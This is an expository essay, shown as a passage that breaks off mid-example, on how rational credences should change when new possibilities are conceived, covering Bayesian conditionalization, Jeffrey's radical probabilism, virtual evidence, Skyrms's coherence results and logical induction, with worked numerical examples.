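# Radical probabilism, logical induction and reverse Bayesianism: how beliefs should change when new possibilities are conceived

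## Belief change when the list of possibilities is incomplete

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and asks which degrees of belief, and which changes in them, are rational. Its standard rule of learning assumes a complete list of possibilities. The agent spreads her confidence over the list and rules out possibilities as she gets evidence. But people also learn by thinking of a possibility that was not on the list, as when a physicist proposes a theory that nobody had considered. Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theories, and economists study it as unawareness. Radical probabilism, logical induction and reverse Bayesianism are accounts of rational belief that loosen or extend the standard rule, and they differ in how much of it they keep.

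### Credences and the standard rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a person who is deciding whether to see tonight's film at her local cinema. She knows that the cinema shows one foreign film each evening. The languages she considers are French and German, and the genres are thriller and comedy. She thinks German twice as likely as French. Suppose also that she finds the two genres equally likely and thinks that the language of the film has no bearing on its genre. Her credences are then:

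| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| German | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Her algebra is the set of propositions to which she assigns credences. An algebra is closed under "and", "or" and "not", so if it contains "the film is French" and "the film is a thriller", it also contains "the film is a French thriller", "the film is French or a thriller" and "the film is not French". The four cells of the table generate sixteen propositions, including the contradiction, which is true in no cell and has credence 0, and the tautology, which is true in every cell and has credence 1. When two propositions exclude each other, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences, so her credence that the film is German is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

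One well-known argument that credences should obey these rules of probability is based on betting. Suppose that an agent's credence in a proposition is also the price, in dollars, that she would pay for a bet returning $1 if the proposition is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence 0.51 in some proposition S and credence 0.51 in not-S. She will pay 51 cents each for a bet on S and a bet on not-S. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends $1.02 to collect $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the general result that an agent is safe from every such set of bets if and only if her betting odds conform to the probability calculus. Those who doubt that bets reveal much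 about belief can appeal to accuracy instead. According to this parallel argument, if an agent's credences break the rules, some alternative set that obeys them is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

Both arguments, in this form, concern credences at a single time. For change over time, the standard Bayesian rule is conditionalization: after learning A with certainty, and nothing more, the agent's new credence in B should equal her old credence in B given A. Writing P for the old credences and P′ for the new ones,

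P′(B) = P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

Suppose the filmgoer learns for certain that the film is not a French comedy. Her credence in that cell drops to 0. Her credences in the other three cells added up to 5/6, so she divides each by 5/6, which gives 1/5 for a French thriller and 2/5 each for a German thriller and a German comedy. Her credence in a thriller has risen from 1/2 to 3/5. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, pictures this update as cutting away part of a rectangle and scaling up the rest until its area is 1 again.

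Conditionalization is equivalent to two separate conditions taken together, and much of the later debate is about which of them an account gives up. Certainty requires that P′(A) = 1, so the agent becomes sure of what she has learned. Rigidity requires that P′(B | A) = P(B | A), so her credences conditional on what she has learned stay the same. These conditions imply the rule because once A has credence 1, the part of B outside A has credence 0, so P′(B) equals P′(B | A), which by rigidity equals P(B | A). Conversely, substituting A for B in the rule gives P′(A) = P(A | A) = 1, which is certainty. Rigidity then follows, because P′(B | A) = P′(A & B) / P′(A) = P(B | A) / 1.

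Steele and Stefánsson read certainty and rigidity together as a conservative policy. Certainty identifies the credence that experience changes directly, and rigidity limits how the rest can change. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, keeps rigidity but drops certainty, so a proposition may move to any new probability. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, states rigidity in terms of ratios. If two propositions each entail the evidence, learning it does not change the ratio between their credences. In the example, a German thriller is twice as likely as a French thriller before learning, and remains so afterward, when the credences are 2/5 and 1/5.

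### Learning a fact and conceiving a possibility

Awareness growth is coming to entertain a proposition that one had not conceived before. Pettigrew uses an example to show how this differs from learning whether a familiar proposition is true. You sort people into liberals, centrists and conservatives, and your credences that your friend Jan belongs to each group are 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12, respectively. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, conditionalization changes these to 3/5, 2/5 and 0. Now suppose instead that you acquire the concept *leftist* without learning anything about Jan. You can now form the proposition that Jan is a leftist, to which you had previously assigned no credence, not even zero. What should your credence in it be, and should the other three change?

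Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness in this sense includes dramatic cases in which nobody yet has the concept. Their example is the early industrialists, who could not have weighed a global greenhouse effect in their decisions because the idea lay beyond the science they had. It also includes cases in which the agent has the concepts but overlooks the possibility. They describe a conservationist who plans to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus and, though she knows what moths and pests are, does not consider that the moth might eat native plants too. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people with other purposes might call some of these cases mere mistakes. The difference matters because a rule for changing beliefs after a lapse of attention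 may not suit a scientific revolution.

News can be surprising without involving awareness growth. Suppose the conservationist had allowed for a drought but did not expect to learn whether one was coming before she had to choose. If she then hears that a drought is coming, she can conditionalize on the news in the ordinary way, because her algebra already contained the proposition "there will be a drought".

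Awareness can grow in two main ways, and the cinema example illustrates both. The first is refinement, which splits old possibilities into finer ones. The filmgoer reflects that her French and German are poor, and that her enjoyment will depend on whether the film's language is easy or hard. Each cell of her table splits in two, so that "French thriller" becomes "French thriller in easy language" and "French thriller in hard language", and four possibilities become eight. Refinement need not be uniform. If the language in all German films were about equally difficult, only the French cells would split, and she would have six possibilities.

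In the second, she realizes that the film might be a drama, so "thriller or comedy" does not cover every case. This adds two new cells, "French drama" and "German drama", to the four she had, without splitting any of them. Awareness growth of this kind, which adds a possibility outside all those previously listed, is called expansion.

A single observation may produce both refinement and expansion. Aronowitz imagines finding pears in the fridge and wondering whether her roommate went shopping. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers. This observation refines the possibility "pears" into shop pears and farm pears. It also expands her list of explanations, adding a surprise visit from a friend who grows pears to "my roommate shopped" and "no one shopped".

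### Why conditionalization gives no answer

In the refinement, the filmgoer would need a prior credence in "the language is easy" to conditionalize on it, and she has none because the proposition was not in her algebra. Having no credence is different from having a credence of 0, which is an opinion. Conditionalization also doesn't settle how to fill in the eight new cells. If her credence in a French thriller stays at 1/6, the easy and hard versions must add up to 1/6, but any split between them meets that requirement, including all-easy and all-hard. Keeping that credence at 1/6 is itself an extra assumption, because conditionalization relates two sets of credences over the same algebra, and here the algebra has changed.

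Expansion raises a further difficulty, because conditionalizing cannot give the new possibility a positive probability. Before she thought of dramas, the filmgoer was certain that the film was a thriller or a comedy, with credence 1/2 in each. Suppose we add "drama" to her old algebra after the fact. A drama is neither a thriller nor a comedy, so the only credence left for it is 1 − 1 = 0. If she then learns any proposition E that had positive probability, her new credence in a drama is P(drama & E) / P(E). The numerator cannot exceed P(drama), so her new credence is also 0, and it stays 0 however many times she conditionalizes. Conditionalizing on "the film is a drama" itself would mean dividing 0 by 0. The same argument applies to any agent who is certain of "X or Y" and then encounters a rival Z that excludes both.

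The two cases also differ arithmetically. After the refinement, all four old cells could keep their old totals, and the open question is whether they should. After the expansion, at least one of them must lose credence if dramas are to have any, because the four already add up to 1. The probability rules do not determine which cells should lose credence or how much. The expansion also means that some old propositions are no longer equivalent. In the first table, "not a thriller" and "a comedy" were true in exactly the same cells, and so had the same credence. Once dramas are on the list, "not a thriller" covers them too, but "a comedy" does not.

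Many Bayesians read conditionalization as a rule about plans. On this reading, before the evidence arrives, an agent should plan to conditionalize on whatever evidence she receives. Steele and Stefánsson point out that this reading has no obvious counterpart for awareness growth. An agent who could plan how to respond to thinking of dramas would already have thought of them. At most, she can plan for some new idea that she can describe only vaguely.

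One response is that this is a human failing, and that a perfectly rational agent would have had every possibility on her list from the start. The philosopher Clark Glymour, who raised the problem of new theories in 1980, anticipated this response. As Aronowitz reports, he answered that it conflicts with the aim of using Bayesian theory to explain scientific argument, even ideal scientific argument. A second response comes from Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) shaped modern decision theory. He held that people in practice confine their attention to "small worlds", each a decision problem with its own list of possibilities. But he admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing these small worlds, and the trouble with new ideas arises exactly when someone moves from one to another. A third response is to reserve some probability in advance for a catch-all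 such as "none of the above".

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have also studied this problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, as any physical machine must be. Because the agent is smaller than its world, it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of that world, let alone one for every way the world might be, so the true hypothesis is missing from its list. The agent can still predict well if its list contains a hypothesis that does. *Embedded World-Models*, which the same two researchers wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis some initial probability will never predict much worse than that hypothesis does, whether or not the truth is on the list. But the agent's credences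 may swing back and forth for ever, and its estimates of causes and averages may be badly wrong. Its concepts may also change as it learns. Demski and Garrabrant call it an "ontological crisis" when an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, was specified in terms that do not match the real world. A limited agent may also have the right hypothesis but be unable to work out what follows from it. This logical uncertainty is easy to confuse with unawareness, but it concerns propositions the agent can already state, whereas the filmgoer could not have asked herself how likely a drama was.

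Some philosophers think the total evidence always fixes a single correct set of credences. On this view, as Pettigrew notes, belief change poses no special problem here, because an agent whose awareness has just grown should adopt the credences that are correct for her now, whatever her earlier ones were. Everyone else still has to say how, if at all, the filmgoer's old credences of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 should constrain her new ones once she has thought of easy and hard language, or of dramas.

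Jeffrey's radical probabilism allows credences to change without any proposition becoming certain and without a fixed rule for deriving the new credences from the old. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed for reasoning about mathematics, treats credences as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit them. Reverse Bayesianism, proposed by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, directly addresses what happens when someone conceives of new possibilities, and keeps the probability ratios between the old ones unchanged.

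## Jeffrey's radical probabilism: belief change without a fixed updating rule

Richard Jeffrey thought that conditionalization describes only one of the ways a reasonable person can change her mind. He began work on an alternative in his 1957 doctoral dissertation and developed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He opposed Clarence Irving Lewis, whose dictum was "No probability without certainty". In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) traces the dictum to the idea that people must update their probabilities by conditioning on the evidence, a requirement Jeffrey regarded as a straitjacket.

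Jeffrey's solution was to stop looking for certainties underlying probable beliefs. Skyrms's *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* opens by quoting a passage in which Jeffrey proposed to "make the concept of belief do the work" that philosophers had given to knowledge. He called this philosophy radical probabilism.

### Observations that nobody is certain of

Suppose a buyer looks at a cloth in poor light, and her credence that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.8. To explain this change by conditionalization, we must identify a proposition E that she has just learned with certainty, such that her earlier credence in "red" given E was 0.8.

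Abram Demski, the alignment researcher who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, imagines Jeffrey arguing this point with a defender of the standard rule. "I am looking at a cloth" is very probable but not certain. "I am having some experience" may be certain, but it does not favour red over brown. A description of the light reaching the observer's retinas would be specific enough, but she has no opinions about that light. There is also no obvious place in the nervous system that holds a perfectly certain record, because the retina processes its signals before sending them on, and each later stage adds noise.

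The defender can reasonably reply that E should be "my visual system received a signal of such-and-such a kind", and that the noise affects how probable E is if the cloth is red. Conditionalization then works as usual. This suits a machine, whose designers can treat the message from its camera as given even if the camera is unreliable. But the agent now needs credences about everything that might distort the signal, and most people have none. Demski, though sympathetic to Jeffrey, admits that he hasn't seen Jeffrey explain how to build a system without some boundary at which input turns into evidence. So the argument leaves open whether some agents have observations they are certain of, but it makes it hard to insist that every rational agent must have them.

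### The formula for an uncertain observation

Jeffrey still had to say how the buyer's other credences should move when "red" goes to 0.8. Let A be "the cloth is red" and B be "my sister will like it". Whatever her new credences are, they must obey the probability rules, so

P′(B) = P′(A)·P′(B | A) + P′(not A)·P′(B | not A).

Now assume rigidity for both A and not-A. The glance changed her mind about the colour, but it didn't change how likely she thinks her sister is to like a red cloth, or a cloth of another colour. The old conditional credences can therefore replace the new ones. Writing c for the new credence in A gives Jeffrey conditioning:

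P′(B) = c·P(B | A) + (1 − c)·P(B | not A).

Suppose the buyer's credence in B, that her sister will like the cloth, is 0.9 given that it is red and 0.2 given that it is not. Before the glance, her credence in B was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Afterward it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the light had made her certain that the cloth was red, c would have been 1 and the formula would have given 0.9, as conditionalization does. With more than two possible colours, she multiplies her old credence in B given each colour by her new credence in that colour, and adds the results.

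Rigidity doesn't always hold. Suppose the glance also shows the buyer that the cloth is shiny, and her sister dislikes shiny things. Her credence that her sister will like the cloth if it is red should then fall below 0.9, so the formula would give the wrong answer. She could fix this by using a finer partition, with cells such as "red and shiny", but she would have to judge for herself what the glance affected directly, because the formula doesn't specify it.

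This is one reason Jeffrey did not treat his formula as a law to replace the old one. Skyrms makes the condition precise with a three-day example. Today the buyer has the credences above, tomorrow she sees the cloth in poor light, and the day after she sees it in daylight and learns its colour. Suppose that between today and the end she learns only about the colour, so her final credences are today's credences conditional on "red" or on "not red". Skyrms calls this the sufficiency of the partition. Her final credence in "red, and my sister will like it" will be 0.9 if the cloth is red and 0 if it is not. Her final credence in "not red, and my sister will like it" will be 0 if the cloth is red and 0.2 if it is not. To be safe from a sure loss, each of tomorrow's credences must be a weighted average of its two possible final values, with the same weights for both. If tomorrow's credence in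 "red" is 0.8, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the two credences are 0.72 and 0.04. Her credence that her sister will like the cloth is their sum, 0.76, as in Jeffrey's formula.

The argument fails without sufficiency. Skyrms adds that the argument for conditionalizing on A also depends on an assumption, namely that the agent has learned only that A is true. Defenders of conditionalization therefore can't object to Jeffrey's extra assumption while relying on a similar one.

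### Changes of mind that nobody planned

Demski calls a change of credence a "fluid update" if it need not satisfy rigidity and the agent could not plan it in advance. Some responses to evidence are easy to plan. A person may have decided long ago that if she saw little green men climb out of a spacecraft, she would conclude that she was hallucinating. But if someone showed her a convincing proof of a mathematical claim that most experts think false, she might have no idea what she would end up believing until she had studied the proof.

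The buyer could also make a fluid update without a new observation. On the way home she thinks about her sister's flat and realizes that a red cloth would clash with the carpet. Her credence that her sister will like the cloth if it is red drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Her credence in "red" stays at 0.8, so her credence in B falls from 0.76 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Rigidity with respect to colour has failed, but Jeffrey would not call her irrational for that.

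According to Demski, the betting arguments for conditionalization and for Jeffrey's formula do not apply to her, because they assume that the agent knows how she would respond to what she learns. An agent with such a plan should conditionalize if she expects to learn something with certainty, and should use Jeffrey conditioning if she expects to learn only that something is more or less probable. An agent without a plan does not have to follow either rule.

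An obvious objection is that this gives a thinker no guidance. A theory of rational belief is supposed to tell people what to believe, but any formula that did so would be predictable, and the betting arguments would apply again. Demski's imagined Jeffrey answers that epistemology can give useful advice without a formula, and that people often can't say why they changed their minds. That is true, but a radical probabilist still has to explain where each update came from, whereas a conditionalizer only has to explain her initial credences, because her evidence settles the rest.

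Lyle Zynda's essay *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006) argues that Jeffrey's view can withstand two related objections. The first is that Jeffrey could not consistently regard probabilities as subjective and also regard some probability judgments as better than others. The second is that a decision theory built on his view has no normative force. Huttegger, who works in Jeffrey's tradition, tries to extend Bayesian learning theory to learners with much poorer information than the standard theory assumes, which would give Jeffrey's view more positive content.

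### Order and virtual evidence

Jeffrey conditioning is odd in that the order of an agent's updates can affect her final beliefs. Order makes no difference under conditionalization, because an agent who learns two facts with certainty ends up having conditioned on both.

Suppose the buyer has credence 0.5 that the cloth is red and 0.5 that it is wool, and thinks that red cloths in this market are usually wool. She touches it and moves her credence in "wool" to 0.6. Because she thinks the two properties are correlated, her credence in "red" also rises, to 0.56. She then looks at it and moves her credence in "red" to 0.6, which raises "wool" again, to about 0.62. If she had looked first and touched second, "red" would have ended at about 0.62 and "wool" at 0.6. Moving her credence in "red" to 0.6 is a larger step from 0.5 than from 0.56, so the same glance changes her credences less if it comes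 second.

Jeffrey thought this was a defect in at least some cases and came to favour a different way of describing uncertain evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the same approach as "virtual evidence" in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). It represents an experience by a likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the experience supports each possibility. If the touch favours wool by 3 to 2, the buyer multiplies her credence in every "wool" cell by 3 and in every other cell by 2, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the glance favours red by 3 to 2, she does the same with the "red" cells. Her final credences are the same whichever experience comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The figures below are rounded.

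| | At the start | Jeffrey: touch, then look | Jeffrey: look, then touch | Virtual evidence, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wool | 0.400 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.563 |
| Red, not wool | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Wool, not red | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Neither | 0.400 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.250 |
| Total for red | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| Total for wool | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.656 |

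Either experience alone would raise her credence in one proposition from 0.5 to 0.6 under both methods. The methods give different results when she combines the two experiences, because a final credence reflects both the new evidence and what she thought before, while a likelihood ratio reflects only the new evidence.

This makes virtual evidence useful for pooling the opinions of experts. In an example of Demski's, the owner of an ancient artefact wants to know whether it came from Earth, and starts with odds of 3 to 1 that it did. A metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's reading of its style favours an alien origin by 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 12 to 2, or 6 to 1 for Earth. The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent of each other and of whatever produced the initial odds. If each expert had reported a final probability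 instead, the owner couldn't have told how much came from the evidence and how much from the expert's initial opinion.

The "event" behind a piece of virtual evidence is not in the agent's algebra. The buyer has no proposition for exactly how the cloth felt, and so no credence in "the cloth felt like that and it is wool". She therefore can't calculate the likelihood ratio from conditional probabilities in the standard way, and has to judge it from the experience. For the same reason, she can't test the independence assumption with the usual formula, though Pearl argued that people find independence easier to judge in practice than rigidity.

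A defender of the standard rule can try to supply the missing event. If a neighbour telephones about a burglar alarm, the householder can conditionalize on the proposition "my neighbour called" and get the same result that Pearl gets. Demski accepts this for telephone calls, but he objects that in some other cases the agent works out her new credences first and could construct a suitable likelihood ratio only afterward. Bayes' rule would then describe her update correctly, but she would not have used it to make the update.

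### Every shift is a Jeffrey update

Fluid updates seem to go far beyond Jeffrey's formula. Yet on a finite algebra the formula can represent any of them, provided that no credence rises from 0. Take the finest partition that the algebra allows, whose cells are called atoms. In the filmgoer's case these are the four cells of her table. Any proposition B is either true throughout an atom or false throughout it, so the credence in B given that atom is 1 or 0, both before and after the update. Rigidity therefore holds on this partition whatever the agent does, and Jeffrey's formula reduces to

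P′(B) = the sum of the new credences in the atoms where B is true.

Every probability function satisfies this. Suppose the filmgoer's probabilities for the four cells change from 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 to 1/4 each, for no reason she can name. This is a Jeffrey update on the four cells, and also an update on virtual evidence that favours each French cell over each German cell by 2 to 1.

Skyrms states the result and draws the same conclusion as Jeffrey. Every change of credence fits the formula on some partition, so the formula constrains an agent only if something about the learning situation picks out a coarser partition, as the assumption of sufficiency did for red and not-red. This leaves open what would make a change of credence irrational.

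### What still binds

At any one time, a radical probabilist's credences must obey the probability rules. Skyrms's account of how they must fit together over time starts with a market example that doesn't involve probability. Suppose that tomorrow apples and oranges will either cost $1 each, or $2 for an apple and $1 for an orange. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the money and keep a dollar. Tomorrow an apple will be worth at least as much as an orange, so she can cover the debt with one apple and keep the other. Economists call this sure profit arbitrage. By a theorem from finance, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, arbitrage is possible if and only if today's prices are not a mixture of tomorrow's possible prices, that is, a sum of them with non-negative weights.

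The same theorem applies when the goods are tickets that pay $1 if some proposition is true and the prices are an agent's credences. Her credences today must then be a mixture of the credences she might have tomorrow. Skyrms treats this as the basic requirement of coherence over time and derives coherence at a single time from it. If the truth comes out tomorrow, every ticket will be worth $1 or nothing. When two propositions exclude each other, a ticket on "one or the other" will then be worth as much as the two separate tickets together. Today's prices are a mixture of these possible values, so they add up in the same way. The derivation assumes that the truth will eventually be known and the bets settled. Skyrms notes that an intuitionist, who does not assume that every proposition will turn out true or false, need not accept this assumption, and so need not accept the classical probability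 rules either.

He then adds tickets on what the agent's own credences will be. One ticket pays $1 if her credence in A tomorrow is exactly a. Another pays $1 if her credence tomorrow is a and A is also true. If her credence turns out to be something else, both tickets are worthless. If it is a, the plain ticket is worth $1 and the combined ticket is worth $a, because only the truth of A remains in doubt. In every case the combined ticket is worth a times as much as the plain one, so the same must hold today. Dividing one price by the other gives the condition of self-trust, which applies wherever today's credence in "tomorrow's credence will be a" is above 0:

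P(A | tomorrow's credence in A is a) = a.

The agent's credence in A today equals her current expectation of her credence in A tomorrow, which is the average of the possible values a, each weighted by her credence that it will be tomorrow's value. This condition is called the martingale property.

The buyer's first glance satisfies this condition if, beforehand, she thought she was equally likely to end at 0.8 or 0.2, since the average is 0.5. It would violate the condition if she expected to end at either 0.8 or 0.6. A bookmaker could then buy a ticket on "red" from her today for 50 cents and sell it back to her tomorrow for at least 60. She would lose at least 10 cents even if she followed Jeffrey's formula and kept all her conditional credences fixed. Rigidity on a chosen partition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence over time.

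Something like conditionalization also reappears when the agent has credences about what her credences will be tomorrow. Coherence then requires tomorrow's credences to equal today's credences conditional on what tomorrow's will be. Skyrms stresses that facts about future credences are quite unlike the certain reports of experience that Lewis wanted.

Demski thinks the agent should trust the result of her own careful thinking but not the beliefs that a mind-altering pill would give her. On this view, self-trust does not commit her to accepting anything she later comes to believe. When a reader pressed him, he acknowledged that this distinction was his interpretation and did not follow from the formal conditions.

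The martingale property, that each day's credence in A equals the expected value of the next day's, also limits how long she can go on changing her mind. Over an infinite succession of days, a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as credences do, converges to a limit with probability 1. Skyrms summarizes this as "Coherence entails convergence". The usual proof assumes countable additivity, which extends the addition rule from finitely many exclusive propositions to an infinite sequence of them. Betting arguments support this assumption only if the agent must accept infinitely many bets at once, and Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, would not have required that.

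A more cautious approach allows only finitely many bets at each time. Lane and Sudderth, in *Coherent Predictions are Strategic* (1985), studied a bookmaker who posts odds on a pair of outcomes and on the second outcome given the first. They proved that he can avoid a sure loss if and only if his probabilities are finitely additive and his odds on the pair equal the average of his conditional odds, weighted by how probable he thinks each first outcome is. These "strategic" probabilities satisfy a condition stronger than finite additivity but weaker than countable additivity. Skyrms reports that they suffice for a version of the convergence result, which Zabell sets out in *It All Adds Up* (2002).

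Convergence here means that the agent's credences approach some value, which may not be the truth. The guarantee holds only with probability 1 according to her own credences, so it does not cover events she has ruled out, such as the long-run behaviour of a fair coin when she has considered only biased ones.

### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Demski presented radical probabilism to readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, in a June 2020 talk and a longer essay that followed. He thought these readers had missed the main lesson of logical induction and that Jeffrey's philosophy would convey it with less technical machinery. He describes logical induction as one specific way of filling in Jeffrey's theory.

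Demski's reasons for accepting the view differ from Jeffrey's. Jeffrey started from everyday experiences, such as looking at things in poor light, and wanted to drop assumptions that nobody had justified. Demski finds these reasons weak for people who design artificial agents, since an engineer would hardly choose to make a machine uncertain of its own inputs. He has said that he can't imagine being very interested in the view without the problem of logical uncertainty, and that he is surprised Jeffrey reached it by another route.

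Logical uncertainty explains where unplanned updates come from, which the buyer's case did not. A computer program may follow a fixed rule and still be unable to predict its own later credences, because running a long calculation may be the only way to find out its result. For example, a quick test may suggest that a large number is very probably prime, and the program then has to adjust its other credences to a mathematical claim it has not proved. Hours later, it may revise them again without having observed anything new. This also answers the objection that any formula for updating would be predictable, since someone can know the formula in full without knowing its output.

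### The fixed algebra

In *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005), the philosopher Richard Bradley discussed another rule, Adams conditioning, for experiences that directly change a conditional credence, such as the buyer's 0.9 credence that her sister will like the cloth if it is red. In a 2017 book, he defended a version of reverse Bayesianism's ratio rule for agents who become aware of new propositions.

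A further rule is needed when someone conceives of a new possibility, because Jeffrey's does not cover that case. Steele and Stefánsson point out that Jeffrey's rule, like conditionalization, revises credences over a given set of possibilities. Suppose the filmgoer, who has credence 1/2 in "thriller", hears tense music through the cinema wall and moves to 4/5. By Jeffrey's formula, she should lower "comedy" to 1/5. Now suppose the music also makes her think, for the first time, that the film might be a drama. The formula requires an old credence in "drama" given each cell of some old partition, and she has none. A fluid update lets her spread her credence over the old cells in any way she likes, but "drama" is not one of them. Virtual evidence comes from outside her algebra, but it only multiplies the credences of cells already inside it. Nor can she apply the martingale property to "drama",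 because she had no earlier credence in it to compare with a later one.

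## Logical induction: probabilities as prices that traders cannot exploit

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states a condition that such probabilities should meet and gives an algorithm that meets it. The condition resembles the rule against Dutch books but is weaker, because a reasoner's probabilities have to withstand only betting strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time, and only in the long run.

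### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

You have logical uncertainty when you could work out an answer without observing anything, but haven't done the calculation. For example, a computer's screen might show "odd" or "even" depending on the 87,653rd digit of pi. If you know that this is what the program calculates, you could work out what the screen shows without looking at it. You couldn't do this if the result depended on a coin that someone had tossed in another room.

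The probability rules forbid a credence of 1/10 that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, even though that credence seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. If A implies B, the rules require the credence in B to be at least as high as the credence in A. In standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and an agent who is certain of the sum must also be certain of the digit. If the digit is not a 7, her credence that it is must be 0. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this difficulty as early as 1950.

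The betting argument for the probability rules has the same problem. An agent with credence 1/10 will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that it is a 7 can buy the ticket for a sure gain of 90 cents. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, an agent can pass de Finetti's version of this betting test only by knowing every logical truth. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had already called for a weaker test, and logical induction is an attempt to supply one.

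### Sentences as shares

The framework starts from a source of proofs that Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. This program produces a finite set of accepted sentences each day and never withdraws any. In their standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The process resembles a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database.

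Every day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price can serve as a credence. For a sentence φ, P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 0.1 means that on day n anyone may buy a share in φ from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 10 cents. The prices need not obey the probability rules on any particular day.

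A trader is a program that produces an order for each day. Suppose that φ costs 40 cents and another sentence, ψ, costs 30 cents. A trader buys three shares in φ for $1.20 and sells two shares in ψ for 60 cents, so it has spent 60 cents overall. Selling shares that it does not own leaves it owing $2 if ψ is true. Its net worth depends on which sentences are true:

| | φ is true | φ is false |
|---|---|---|
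| ψ is true | $0.40 | −$2.60 |
| ψ is false | $2.40 | −$0.60 |

In this framework, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and if every sentence the deductive process has accepted so far is true in it. At first all four cases in the table may be plausible. If the deductive process then accepts "ψ implies φ", the case in which the trader loses $2.60 is no longer plausible. A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible, because the deductive process may not yet have reached the proof that rules it out.

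Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader to be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to write its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². They also require the number of shares it orders to be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price produces only a small change in the order.

Requiring strategies to be continuous deals with sentences that refer to their own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". A share of this sentence is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one share at any other price would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have a price at which it does neither.

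### Exploitation and the Dutch book

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by its net worth on every day in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process accepts the sentence on day 10. By then the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, and it would lose that money in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, no such world is plausible, so every share is worth $1 and the trader is ahead by 50 cents for every share it has bought. Its possible losses never exceeded $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

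A trader can also do this with sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but don't settle either φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase any number of times.

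The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

A trader can exploit a market without being sure of a profit, whereas a Dutch book guarantees the agent a loss. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, but its price sinks toward 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, yet the number of shares it owns grows without limit. This counts as exploitation because the trader's net worth grows without limit in plausible worlds where φ is true, while it loses at most $1 in those where φ is false. The price of a sentence that the axioms leave open therefore cannot sink to 0 in a logical inductor, and by a similar argument it cannot rise to 1.

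In another respect the criterion is more lenient than the rule against Dutch books. If the prices on one day let a trader make $100 without risk, the reasoner has suffered a sure loss, but the trader has not exploited the market if it can never gain more than that.

### A trader that makes prices settle

The criterion forces the price of every sentence to converge. Suppose the price of φ keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys one share at 40 cents, waits, sells it at 60 cents and starts again. Its first two and a half cycles might go as follows:

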